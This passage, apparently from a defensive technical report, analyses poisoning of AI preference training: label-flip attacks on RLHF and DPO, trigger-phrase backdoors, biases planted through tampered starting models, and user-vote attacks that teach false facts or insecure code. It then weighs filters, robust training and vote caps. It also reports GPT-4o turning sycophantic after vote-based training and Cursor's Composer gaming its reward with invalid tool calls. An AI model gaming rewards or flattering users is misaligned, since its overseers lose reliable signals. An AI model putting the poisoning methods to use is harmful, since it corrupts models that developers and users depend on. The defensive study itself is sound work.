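where φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and answer, and w is a list of weights. If the features stay fixed, a change in the labels affects w only through a sum. Each label's change is multiplied by the difference in features between its two answers, and the results are added up. Two sets of flips with the same sum have the same effect, so the attacker can use the smaller set. When labels greatly outnumber features, there are many sets to choose from.

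Kusaka and colleagues applied this idea to RankPoison's 5% attack on three open models. The attack then needed 8–13% fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and 20–30% fewer on one of about 161,000. It needed just as many as before on a dataset of 3,820, where the features outnumbered the labels. With more data, the attacker could cut a larger share of the flips.

The reductions are modest, with the largest lowering the share of corrupted labels from 5% to about 3.5%. Some of them also weakened the attack. On the larger dataset, Phi-3.5-mini gave answers 55% longer than normal after the original attack and 27% longer after the one with fewer corrupted labels. The mathematics also assumes that an attacker can change the probability of a label by any fraction, while a real attacker can only flip a label or leave it alone.

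### How many labels an attacker must control

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, look for the smallest number of flipped preference labels that could make an attack succeed. They study DPO with log-linear policies, which are simple models in which fixed features and adjustable weights determine the probability of each answer. For these models, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the loss by the same amount whatever the current weights are, because the sigmoid function in the loss satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1.

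The firm X example works the same way. At the culprit's target of d = −1.10, the slope of the original loss is 40 · 0.25 − 30 = −20. Each flip of a critical vote adds 1 to the slope, so the culprit needs 20 flips to bring the slope to zero and make training settle at the target.

With many features, the gradient is a list of numbers instead of a single slope, and Yang and colleagues prove that

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

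Here g is the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants, and ‖g‖ is its length. The 2 appears because each answer's features have a length of at most 1, so the features of two answers can differ by at most 2. A target that conflicts strongly with the honest data has a large gradient and needs more flips.

For a simple model, it is possible to prove under certain conditions that no attack with a given number of label flips can reach its target. An attack is harder when each comparison has little influence and the comparisons push the model in different directions, because the flips then don't add up to a large shift. Such a guarantee would be useful to a developer, but it covers only one target at a time and depends on the model being simple. In a full language model, the effect of a flip generally changes as the weights change.

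The researchers tested their algorithms on two small sets of real data, with 50 and 401 comparisons from a public dataset of Reddit preferences. For each, they first constructed a set of label flips that would work and then checked whether the algorithms could find it. With 50 comparisons, both algorithms found all seven flips. The tests show that an attacker can find an efficient set of flips when one exists, but not how often real datasets contain one.

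*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on how many new comparisons an attacker needs to add. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The same is true in the example of X. If there are n labels about X and three quarters are critical, reversing the ratio takes 2n added labels, which is 80 when n is 40. For a narrow attack, though, n is only the number of labels on that topic, which may stay small while the dataset grows.

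Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training setup and the starting model and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. Real attackers will usually need more comparisons than this one. The results also complicate the ranking of DPO and RLHF, because they suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than RLHF does when the attacker's target is far away. That result is theoretical and applies to simple models, while Pathmanathan and colleagues tested real language models with a specially chosen attack. Neither study gives a developer a good reason to choose between DPO and RLHF based on resistance to poisoning.

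### What the attackers in the experiments knew

In most of these experiments, the attacker could see the whole dataset and train a clean model on it before choosing what to corrupt. An employee with access to the preference store might be able to do that. If the developer trains on a public dataset, as these researchers did, anyone might be able to. If the dataset is private, a bribed annotator sees only the comparisons they label, and a rival company sees none.

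Limiting what an attacker knows does not always help the defender much. Wu and colleagues hid part of the data from their attacker and found that the attack's success fell fairly slowly, but they tested this on robot control and video games, not language models. Not knowing the model may hinder an attacker more. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the most influential 0.5% of pairs for different models and found a 22% overlap between Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, but almost none between Llama 2 7B and either of them. An attacker who chose pairs using the wrong model might do little better than one who chose at random.

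The experiments in the table used open models with at most 11 billion weights, and Kusaka and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion. Leading developers train much larger models on private labels, and often collect new labels for each version. The published percentages are therefore most informative about what a knowledgeable insider could do at a company that trains small models. An ordinary annotator who blindly flipped the same number of labels would probably have less effect than these percentages suggest.

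For a narrow topic, however, the annotator can choose which labels to corrupt just by reading the comparisons. Anyone can tell which answer is critical of X, and the calculation assumes no other knowledge.

### The 250-document result

The best-known result about small amounts of poison concerns pretraining text rather than labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing in documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the trigger, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

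For this kind of backdoor, the experiment is strong evidence against the common assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger datasets safer. It does not show that 250 false preference labels would corrupt a model of any size. A poisoned document contains the exact text the attacker wants the model to produce, whereas a preference label only records a choice between two existing answers. The trigger was also a rare string with almost no clean examples to compete with it, while false labels about X compete with the forty honest ones. If there were 4,000 honest labels, reversing the result would take 2,000 flips.

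Souly and colleagues reported a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning examples, which come later in training but still contain full text. In applying these findings to preference labels, defenders should count the corrupted items and compare them with the honest items on the same subject.

Later training can also undo an early attack. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on two families of open models, Llama-3 (8B) and Qwen3 (several sizes). The researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then ran DPO on clean preference labels. Afterwards, answers with and without the trigger received similar reward scores, so the clean labels had disabled the backdoor. An attacker who has already poisoned an earlier stage therefore has a reason to corrupt the preference labels as well.

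### Honest labels that teach a bias

An attacker can also alter the items being compared without changing any labels. *BadReward* (2025) demonstrates this for image generators. The attack alters some of the images in a preference dataset so that the reward model confuses their features with those of quite different images. The altered images still look natural and their labels are honest, but the reward model learns the wrong preference, and the image generator trained with it learns that preference too.

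A language model's own answers can bias the reward model trained on them. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that annotators judge the model's own answers and that a label doesn't record why one of them won. If the better answers also happen to carry a bias, annotators who choose them for their quality will favor the bias too. The reward model then rewards both, and training strengthens both.

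To demonstrate this, the researchers prepared a copy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the copy tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. Another model, GPT-4.1, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41% of the pairs, only the best answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the worst did. With human annotators, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

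After training with either PPO or DPO, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time.

The researchers then tried nine other biases, including sexist claims, a wish to keep existing, and promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. For these they used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. All nine biases became more common as the number of answers grew.

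The reward model amplifies the bias because the biased answers also tend to be better. Having it choose among 16 answers, instead of accepting the first, raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 11% to 33% even when the difference in quality was slight. The share did not rise when there was no real difference in quality. Hahm and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with four outside ones that preferred answers without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. These still amplified the bias because they correctly scored the better answers higher.

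The effect was much weaker in models that had not been prepared this way. The researchers trained reward models on the biased comparisons, then used those reward models to train two clean models. Mentions of AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a further test, they mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset. The bias grew about as much when 5% of the pairs were biased as it did with the original tampered data.

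Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether alignment tampering arises in normal training. They built the link between bias and quality on purpose, and a model is unlikely to learn by accident to write noticeably worse answers whenever it is unbiased. Weaker links are more plausible, for example if the most knowledgeable writing about an industry also tends to be hostile to one firm in it. Repeated rounds of RLHF with fresh labels reduced the bias but also slowed the improvement in quality, and the researchers' detection test had a false-positive rate of 56%.

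The hypothetical developer would be at risk if it started from an open model that someone had prepared so that its best answers about X were critical of X. Honest annotators who followed their instructions could then cast all 30 votes against X, and an investigation of their accounts would find nothing. The developer would have to check where the starting model came from and whether annotators still preferred the critical answers when both answers were equally well written.

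## Screening preference labels and training to limit the damage

If twenty false labels can reverse a model's stance on a company, inspecting the finished dataset is a late defence. The cheaper defences start earlier, when labellers are assigned to examples.

### Choosing annotators and assigning their work

A developer that buys labels from a vendor should find out how the vendor checks identities and which of its staff can decide who sees a task. Identity checks make it harder for one person to run several accounts, but they don't prevent someone who was honest when hired from later accepting a bribe.

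Random assignment limits how many comparisons about firm X a bribed annotator can label. If software gives each of the forty comparisons to one of 200 annotators at random, any particular annotator has an 18% chance of seeing at least one and less than a 2% chance of seeing two or more. This protection disappears if annotators can skip tasks freely, because a bribed annotator can keep skipping until X comes up. The platform should therefore limit skips and log them. The developer can also check whether the vendor assigns tasks at random by counting how many of the forty comparisons each annotator received. If assignment is random, the chance that any of the 200 receives five or more is well below one in a thousand, so a count that high suggests the vendor broke the rule. None of this stops an engineer from editing the labels afterwards.

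Overlapping labels, where several people judge the same comparison, let honest annotators outvote a dishonest one. How well this works depends on how much the honest annotators agree. Suppose three people judge each comparison, the majority wins, and one of the three is dishonest. On a factual question that honest annotators get right 95% of the time, the false answer wins about 10% of the time. If honest annotators are evenly split about X, the dishonest annotator's side wins 75% of the time instead of 50%. Overlap therefore protects least on matters of taste, where a false vote is also hardest to recognise. Labelling everything three times would triple the cost, while adding two votes to each comparison about X would take only 80 more labels. But the developer would have to guess beforehand that X needed protecting.

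Developers can also mix in comparisons whose correct answers they already know. If 25 of an annotator's 500 items are of this kind, someone who clicks at random has about a 0.2% chance of getting 20 or more of them right. Experts should write the answer key, because annotators tend to prefer fluent wrong answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a common error, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose standards drift over time.

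Known-answer items catch bots, careless workers and people who misread the instructions, but they miss a bribed annotator who is honest about everything except X. Nobody can write an answer key for whether X deserves criticism, though an expert can write one for whether a response invented a lawsuit against X.

### Scoring annotators

Once several annotators have labeled the same comparisons, software can estimate how reliable each annotator is. A typical method begins with the majority answer to each comparison and scores annotators by how often they agree with it. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to people with high scores, and repeats until the results settle.

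*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that uses such scores in training, so that labels from less reliable annotators have less influence on the model. The method requires a record of who gave each label. HelpSteer2, one of the study's datasets, has no annotator IDs, so the researchers used each annotation's position as a substitute and warned that this could add noise. A developer that removes names for privacy should keep a stable pseudonym for each annotator.

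The method addresses inconsistency, but a bribed annotator may hardly look inconsistent. If someone who normally agrees with the majority on 75% of 500 labels lied on 20 comparisons about X, where opinion is evenly split, their expected agreement would fall only to about 74%, and chance alone moves it by about two points. Scoring each topic separately is more sensitive. When honest opinion is evenly split, 20 votes out of 20 for X would happen by chance about once in a million times, although someone who sincerely admires X would vote the same way.

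### When most flags are wrong

After collecting the labels, the developer can run a filter over the whole dataset. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 labels are false, and the filter catches 90% of false labels with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 18 of the 20 false labels and about 1,000 of the other 99,980, so fewer than 2% of the flagged labels are false. For half of them to be false, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.018%.

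A second filter with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. The labels that both flagged would then include about 16 false ones and 10 honest ones. In practice, two filters are likely to misclassify the same unusual labels.

How the developer handles flagged labels matters as much as how accurate the flags are. Suppose the 20 false labels are the flipped votes from the earlier example, which left 10 critical votes about X and 30 favourable ones. Deleting the 18 flagged votes leaves 10 critical and 12 favourable. With β at 0.5, the model then criticises X 41% of the time, compared with 90% before the attack, because deletion doesn't restore the honest votes that the attacker reversed. Reversing every flagged label would restore 18 of them, but it would also falsify about 1,000 honest labels that were wrongly flagged.

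Relabelling is a better use of the flags. Sending each flagged comparison to one new, randomly chosen annotator adds about 1% to the cost of labelling. If the new annotators are split three to one on X, as in the original case, the model ends up criticising X about 67% of the time.

Narrowing the search also makes a flagged label more likely to be false. The same filter, applied only to the forty labels about X, would flag 18 false labels and, on average, 0.2 honest ones. A reason to suspect a particular topic, or a security team's login records for a particular account, can therefore help more than a somewhat better filter.

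### How published filters did

The filters researchers have tried on poisoned preferences fall well short of 90%. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their backdoor study, tested several ideas that had worked on image classifiers.

The spectral method looks at the network's internal representation of each training item and removes items that stand out along the direction of greatest variation. This tends to separate poisoned images from clean ones, but it did not separate poisoned preference pairs, even when they made up 5% of the data and the backdoor worked. Another method groups items by their gradients and discards small, isolated groups. The only groups made up mostly of poisoned items had one to five items each, too few for their removal to matter.

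Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried removing the 10% of the data with the highest loss, reasoning that false labels are hard to fit. This missed most of the poisoned data. Removing items with unusually *low* loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs in an attack that chose them using a model trained on clean data, but did poorly against pairs chosen at random or by their gradients.

Even a filter that catches 60% of poisoned data can remove far more honest labels than false ones when false labels are rare. If the low-loss filter also removed a tenth of the data, about 30% of what it removed was poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. With 20 false labels in 100,000, the same error rates would remove 12 false labels and about 7,400 honest ones.

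Wu and colleagues similarly found that none of several defences designed for other kinds of poisoning worked consistently. On the safety dataset, their attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The attack also barely lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed it.

A likely reason for these failures is that a reversed preference label could look like an honest opinion, whereas a poisoned image in a classifier's training set often has a label that plainly contradicts its content.

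### Looking for suspect labels inside the reward model

*SAFER*, which described the feature-guided label flips mentioned earlier, also uses those features to clean data. The researchers trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and used a sparse autoencoder to extract 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature they compared its total activity in chosen answers, h⁺, with its total in rejected answers, h⁻:

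s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with a large positive s appears mainly in chosen answers, and one with a large negative s mainly in rejected ones. GPT-4o then rated how closely the features with the most extreme scores related to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave identical ratings more than 80% of the time.

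The program also scores each comparison. For each answer, it subtracts the activity of unsafe features from that of safe ones and divides by the answer's length. The comparison's score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. A very low score means the label favours the less safe answer. Unlike a loss value, the score comes with a readable explanation. For instance, the top-ranked feature responds to content that promotes harm or discrimination, so a reviewer can see when a label rewarded such content.

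Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons raised the smaller model's score on a safety test from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing the same share at random gave scores of 93.0 and 94.3. Removing more than 4% helped less, which the researchers attribute to the loss of rare borderline cases needed for training.

These tests cleaned ordinary data with no deliberately flipped labels. The method should probably still work well against an attacker who used the same features to choose which labels to flip, because reversing a label reverses the sign of its score. The high-scoring comparisons such an attacker prefers would drop to the bottom of the list, where cleaning starts, as long as the remaining honest labels still determine which features count as safe. An attacker who chose labels in some other way would be harder to catch. In the case of firm X, the developer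 would need a feature that responds to criticism of X, and a dictionary of 16,384 features may well lack one.

### Training that tolerates flipped labels

Robust training tries to limit the damage without finding the false labels. In October 2026, the researchers who had studied the smallest effective sets of flips published a defence for DPO. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give every comparison an impact score:

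s = β · ‖ψ(x, a) − ψ(x, b)‖

Here ψ is a list of numerical features of a prompt and an answer. The score measures how much flipping the label would change the gradient. It is the same whichever answer won, so the defender can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. Their basic method removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and minimises the usual DPO loss over the rest:

loss = (1 / (N − K)) · Σ ℓᵢ, summed over the N − K comparisons kept

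where ℓᵢ is the DPO loss for one comparison and N is the size of the dataset. A softer version keeps the K comparisons but gives them less weight. Either version can include a penalty, (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_start‖², which pulls the model's weights θ back towards their starting values.

The guarantee covers every possible choice of up to K flipped labels, including a choice by someone who knows the defence. The gradient will differ from the one that ordinary DPO would compute on clean data by at most

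B + K · δ / (N − K)

where B is the distortion that trimming causes even on clean data, and δ is the highest score left after trimming. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a limit on how far the final weights can end up from those of clean training. They assume that the attacker only flips labels, that K is at least the true number of flips, that the policy is log-linear, and that the weights stay within a bounded region during training.

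The limit may not be very informative for a narrow attack. It equals the gradient bound divided by a measure of how well the data determine the weights in the direction where the data are thinnest. If only forty of 100,000 labels concern X, that measure is tiny, and the limit can be loose enough to allow a complete reversal on X.

In the main test, the attacker flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, which the researchers call a severe stress test. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate answers (lower is better).

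| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the highest impact scores | Flips aimed at a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

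Trimming did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped labels, along with many honest ones, and did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement against that attack came from the penalty. Adding trimming to the penalty brought the model about 9% closer to the clean result.

The noise-corrected version shows how much depends on the assumed attacker. If each label flips independently with probability ε, the expected damage is known, and the method subtracts it by replacing each comparison's loss ℓ with

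[(1 − ε) · ℓ − ε · ℓ_flipped] / (1 − 2ε)

where ℓ_flipped is the loss with the two answers swapped. Against random flips, this brought the model four times closer to the clean result than ordinary DPO. Against the targeted attack, it left the model almost four times farther away, because the attacker had not chosen labels at random.

The defences also change the model when there is no attack. On clean data, the penalty alone moved the model by 0.069, and trimming 30% of the data moved it by 0.018. In smaller runs on three datasets, with only 5% of labels flipped, every method that used the penalty ended up farther from the clean model than ordinary DPO did. Against 20 flips in 100,000, such a defence would probably distort the model as a whole more than the attack would.

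K is also hard to choose. Yang and colleagues tried selecting it by comparison with a cleanly trained model, which a real defender would not have. Only 15 of the 36 values they chose were high enough for the guarantee to apply. The tests used small policies built on fixed sentence features, so the method's performance on a full language model is still unknown.

### When the system asks for labels as it learns

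Some systems request new comparisons during training. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, propose a defence for an algorithm that compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference behaviour m times and estimates its reward from the share of comparisons it wins. They assume an attacker who can change at most C of those m results. The defence adjusts the share upwards:

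adjusted share = (m · share + C) / (m + C)

This is the share that would result if C extra annotators had all voted for the new behaviour. The adjustment raises the share most for behaviours that lose often, so an attacker who votes down a good behaviour can't easily stop the algorithm from trying it. With enough comparisons, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The defender has to know C, and C has to be small relative to m. No algorithm can withstand an attacker who can change every result.

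In the paper's simulation, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid where the best action was always to go right, and the attacker wanted it to go down. With the defence in place, the agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as without an attack. However, the paper's formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each action, of which the attacker could flip roughly 5 million, or less than one in a million. No labelling project could collect that many comparisons. The theorem may still help guide design, but the test provides almost no evidence about how the defence would perform against a realistic attack.

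### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble replaces a single reward model with several. The hypothetical developer could divide its annotators into five groups, train a reward model on each group's labels, and use the median of the five scores as the reward. A bribed annotator's labels would affect only one model, no matter how many labels they submitted, and even if two models went wrong, the median would stay within the range of the other three scores. An average would give less protection because a single extreme score can shift it by any amount.

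This design assumes the attacker reaches only a minority of the groups. An engineer who can edit the whole preference store can corrupt all five groups. The models may also share a weakness if they start from the same tampered model. Even independent models may not help if the biased answers are better written, as Hahm and colleagues found when they tried four outside reward models.

Dividing the data also leaves each model with only about eight of the forty comparisons about X. If three quarters of honest votes are critical, a group of eight has an 11% chance of having no critical majority. But if four models reward criticism of X and the fifth strongly penalises it, while all five agree about other companies, the developer knows whose labels to examine. A developer that uses DPO could train such an ensemble just for this check.

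### Annotators who vote tactically

Annotators may also misreport their preferences without a bribe. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who will misstate their preferences if doing so brings the model closer to their own tastes.

Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities. Answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on sources. If both are truthful, A wins with a total value of 1 to B's ¾. If the first labeller pretends to dislike sources as much as the second likes them, their ratings of sources cancel out and B wins by ¾ to ½. The first labeller gains ¼, and the second loses ½.

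The damage can be much worse when a labeller exaggerates how much they value something nobody cares about. For example, 99 labellers might each value an accurate answer at 1 point and be indifferent to bullet points. The hundredth wants an inaccurate answer with 200 bullet points to beat an accurate one with none. If the hundredth claims to value each bullet point at 1 point, the inaccurate answer wins by 200 to 99. Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one such labeller can reduce the group's satisfaction from near its maximum to almost nothing.

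The proof concerns a method that estimates each labeller's values separately and then adds them up. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's votes, and each vote is a single bit. This leaves less room for exaggeration, though labellers may still have reasons to misreport. Researchers developed methods that model people separately in part to represent diverse views better. A developer that adopts one to protect minorities may also give each labeller more power to manipulate the result.

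A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the satisfaction that the best policy would provide, which is 0.5% for 200 labellers. They treat training as an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Everybody else may want the opposite of what the one voter wants, and both of the fixed options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

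The proposed alternative is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's values, takes the median for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under cautious estimates of those medians. People gain little by exaggerating, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme an outlier is. The guarantee assumes that values are linear in known features, that the policy can vary each feature independently, and that everyone has judged a wide enough range of examples.

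It also needs a great many labels. Part of the error bound grows as k · √(d/n), where k is the number of annotators, d the number of features and n the number of labels per person. Ignoring constants, this term is about 9 for 200 annotators with 500 labels each, even with a single feature. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, a bound of 9 guarantees nothing. The incentive result applies only to one person acting alone, so it does not cover a rival who pays a group of annotators to vote together.

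### The cost to honest minorities

Most of these methods treat unusual labels as suspect, including honest ones from people with minority views, so a developer can bias its own model with no attacker involved. In the honest data about X, ten of the forty votes were favourable. If a filter removed five of those as outliers, the count would become 30 to 5, and the model with β at 0.5 would criticise X 97% of the time instead of 90%.

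Filtering can change results substantially. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets lean in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

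Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels never reflected a real preference, since people often answer without holding an opinion or form one on the spot. If so, removing inconsistent annotators may improve the data. But they also note that people interpret the same question differently, so a filter may remove those who read the instructions in an unexpected but reasonable way. The filter can also miss bribed annotators, since they can answer with perfect consistency.

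Before deleting flagged labels, a developer can compare them with the rest by topic and by the annotators' language and region. If a filter removes 1% of labels overall but 20% of those from one country, it is probably removing a point of view. The developer can also store the removed labels separately and restore them if an investigation finds nothing wrong.

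## Using feedback from the public safely

A developer that trains on ratings, edits and accepted suggestions from users of a live product should treat them as untrusted input, just as a careful website treats text that visitors type into a form. These users may have supplied only an email address, and they choose both the question and the vote, whereas paid annotators work under contract on comparisons that someone else picks.

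### Changing a model with votes alone

Developers had some reason to think ratings were safe, because users can only approve or reject what the model has written, and one person's votes are a tiny part of the total. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with only a chat window and rating buttons could still teach a model something false.

In one attack, a user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. The random choice matters because an upvote has little effect on an answer the model was already certain to give.

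The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single votes instead of comparisons. For each rated answer y, it minimises

loss = 1 − σ( f · β · [log(π(y)/π_start(y)) − z] )

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up, which raises the answer's probability, and −1 for a thumbs-down, which lowers it. The term z measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point on that prompt. The formula has no term for who voted or why they asked.

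| What the false votes promoted | False votes | Other feedback | How often the model preferred the false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals called Wag and Drizzle | 200 | 1,800 | 51%, up from 5% |
| The same, with a plain question added to the attacker's prompt | 200 | 1,800 | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial headlines | 1,000 | 2,000 | 85%, up from 27% |
| False financial headlines | 1,000 | 10,000 | 73%, up from 32% |
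| Code that skips a security check | 2,000 | 3,000 | 53%, up from 0–3% |

The headlines included a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500. The faulty code turned off certificate verification, which lets a program confirm that it has reached the real server.

The test questions asked, for example, which of two statements about Apple was correct, without mentioning a random choice. The researchers counted how often the model gave the false statement a higher probability. The votes had therefore affected the model's responses to questions that any user might ask. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so that test would have missed the attack.

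This is good evidence that the route exists, but an attack on a commercial product could need a very different number of votes. Hilel and colleagues simulated the votes and used one model with seven billion weights. The other feedback came from a public dataset that the model had already trained on. None of it concerned the attack's targets, such as Wag or the S&P 500, which probably explains why 10,000 ordinary ratings diluted the attack so little.

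Training a model to prefer the false statement in a pair is also easier than training it to write that statement unprompted. When the researchers later tested open-ended answers, they cut the learning rate to a fifth to stop the model from collapsing, so a model trained as in the table might not have written usable answers. They describe a few hundred votes as enough to make a model write insecure code, but that test used 2,000. They also acknowledge that commercial providers may already filter out votes like these.

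### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the most detail about live training. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept, and that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

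They illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Under this reward, it takes three honest rejections to cancel one false acceptance.

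Cursor trains its larger coding model, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it.

The companies behind the large assistants update their models more slowly, or at least publish less about it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and confirms that one of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user rates a response, the company may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* likewise allows the company to train on rated conversations.

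GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, announced a similar change in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Since 24 April 2026, its terms have allowed training on data from individual users who do not opt out. GitHub says this data includes ratings and the suggestions that users accept or modify. Its business plans are excluded. None of these policies includes a schedule for updates.

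### When honest votes did the damage

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, with no known attacker involved. The update added a reward based on users' votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not show that the votes alone would have made the model sycophantic.

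The checks before release also relied on users' approval. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it, but this kind of trial can't reveal that a model has become too eager to please. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. A product on Cursor's five-hour cycle could have gone through 19 more versions in those four days, each trained on reactions to the one before.

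Composer's training also went wrong without an attacker. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because that avoided a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the invalid requests as failures.

### Tay and the spam filters

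The best-known older case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in March 2016 to learn from conversations on Twitter and other services. Within a day it was posting praise of Hitler. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack, but CNN (2016) reported that users could make Tay repeat anything by typing "repeat after me", so some of its worst posts were copied from users rather than learned.

Spam filters are a closer precedent because they have long learned from users' clicks. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google used "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks to calculate a reputation for each sender. Many users rarely clicked either button, which makes a determined minority more influential. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues found spammers using hijacked webmail accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages (*Spam or ham?*, 2011). Bursztein, a member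 of Google's anti-abuse staff, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that Gmail faced at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

People also use feedback to hurt others. Bursztein describes users of the message board 4chan giving CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to bring down its score, and a black-market post about using Google's systems against a competitor.

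### Delays, caps and weights

The simplest defence is to wait before training on ratings. A two-week delay, for example, would give a developer time to find fake accounts and discard their votes. Cursor's method allows little delay, because it works best when the rated answers come from the model being trained. A developer that needs speed could train quickly on accepted code and still delay training on ratings of chat answers.

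Caps limit how much one account can contribute. The attack on the invented animals took 200 votes, which one person could cast. If each account could cast only five votes on any subject, the same attack would need 40 accounts.

Suppose a rival of X opens 50 fake accounts, and each approves 40 answers critical of X. Honest users cast one vote each and split evenly over the criticism. The table shows the share of counted votes that favour criticism, which would be 50% without the attack.

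| Rule | With 400 honest votes | With 40 honest votes |
|---|---|---|
| No cap (2,000 false votes) | 92% | 99% |
| Five votes per account (250 false votes) | 69% | 93% |
| One vote per account (50 false votes) | 56% | 78% |
| One vote per account, with 45 of the fake accounts linked and counted as one (6 false votes) | 51% | 57% |

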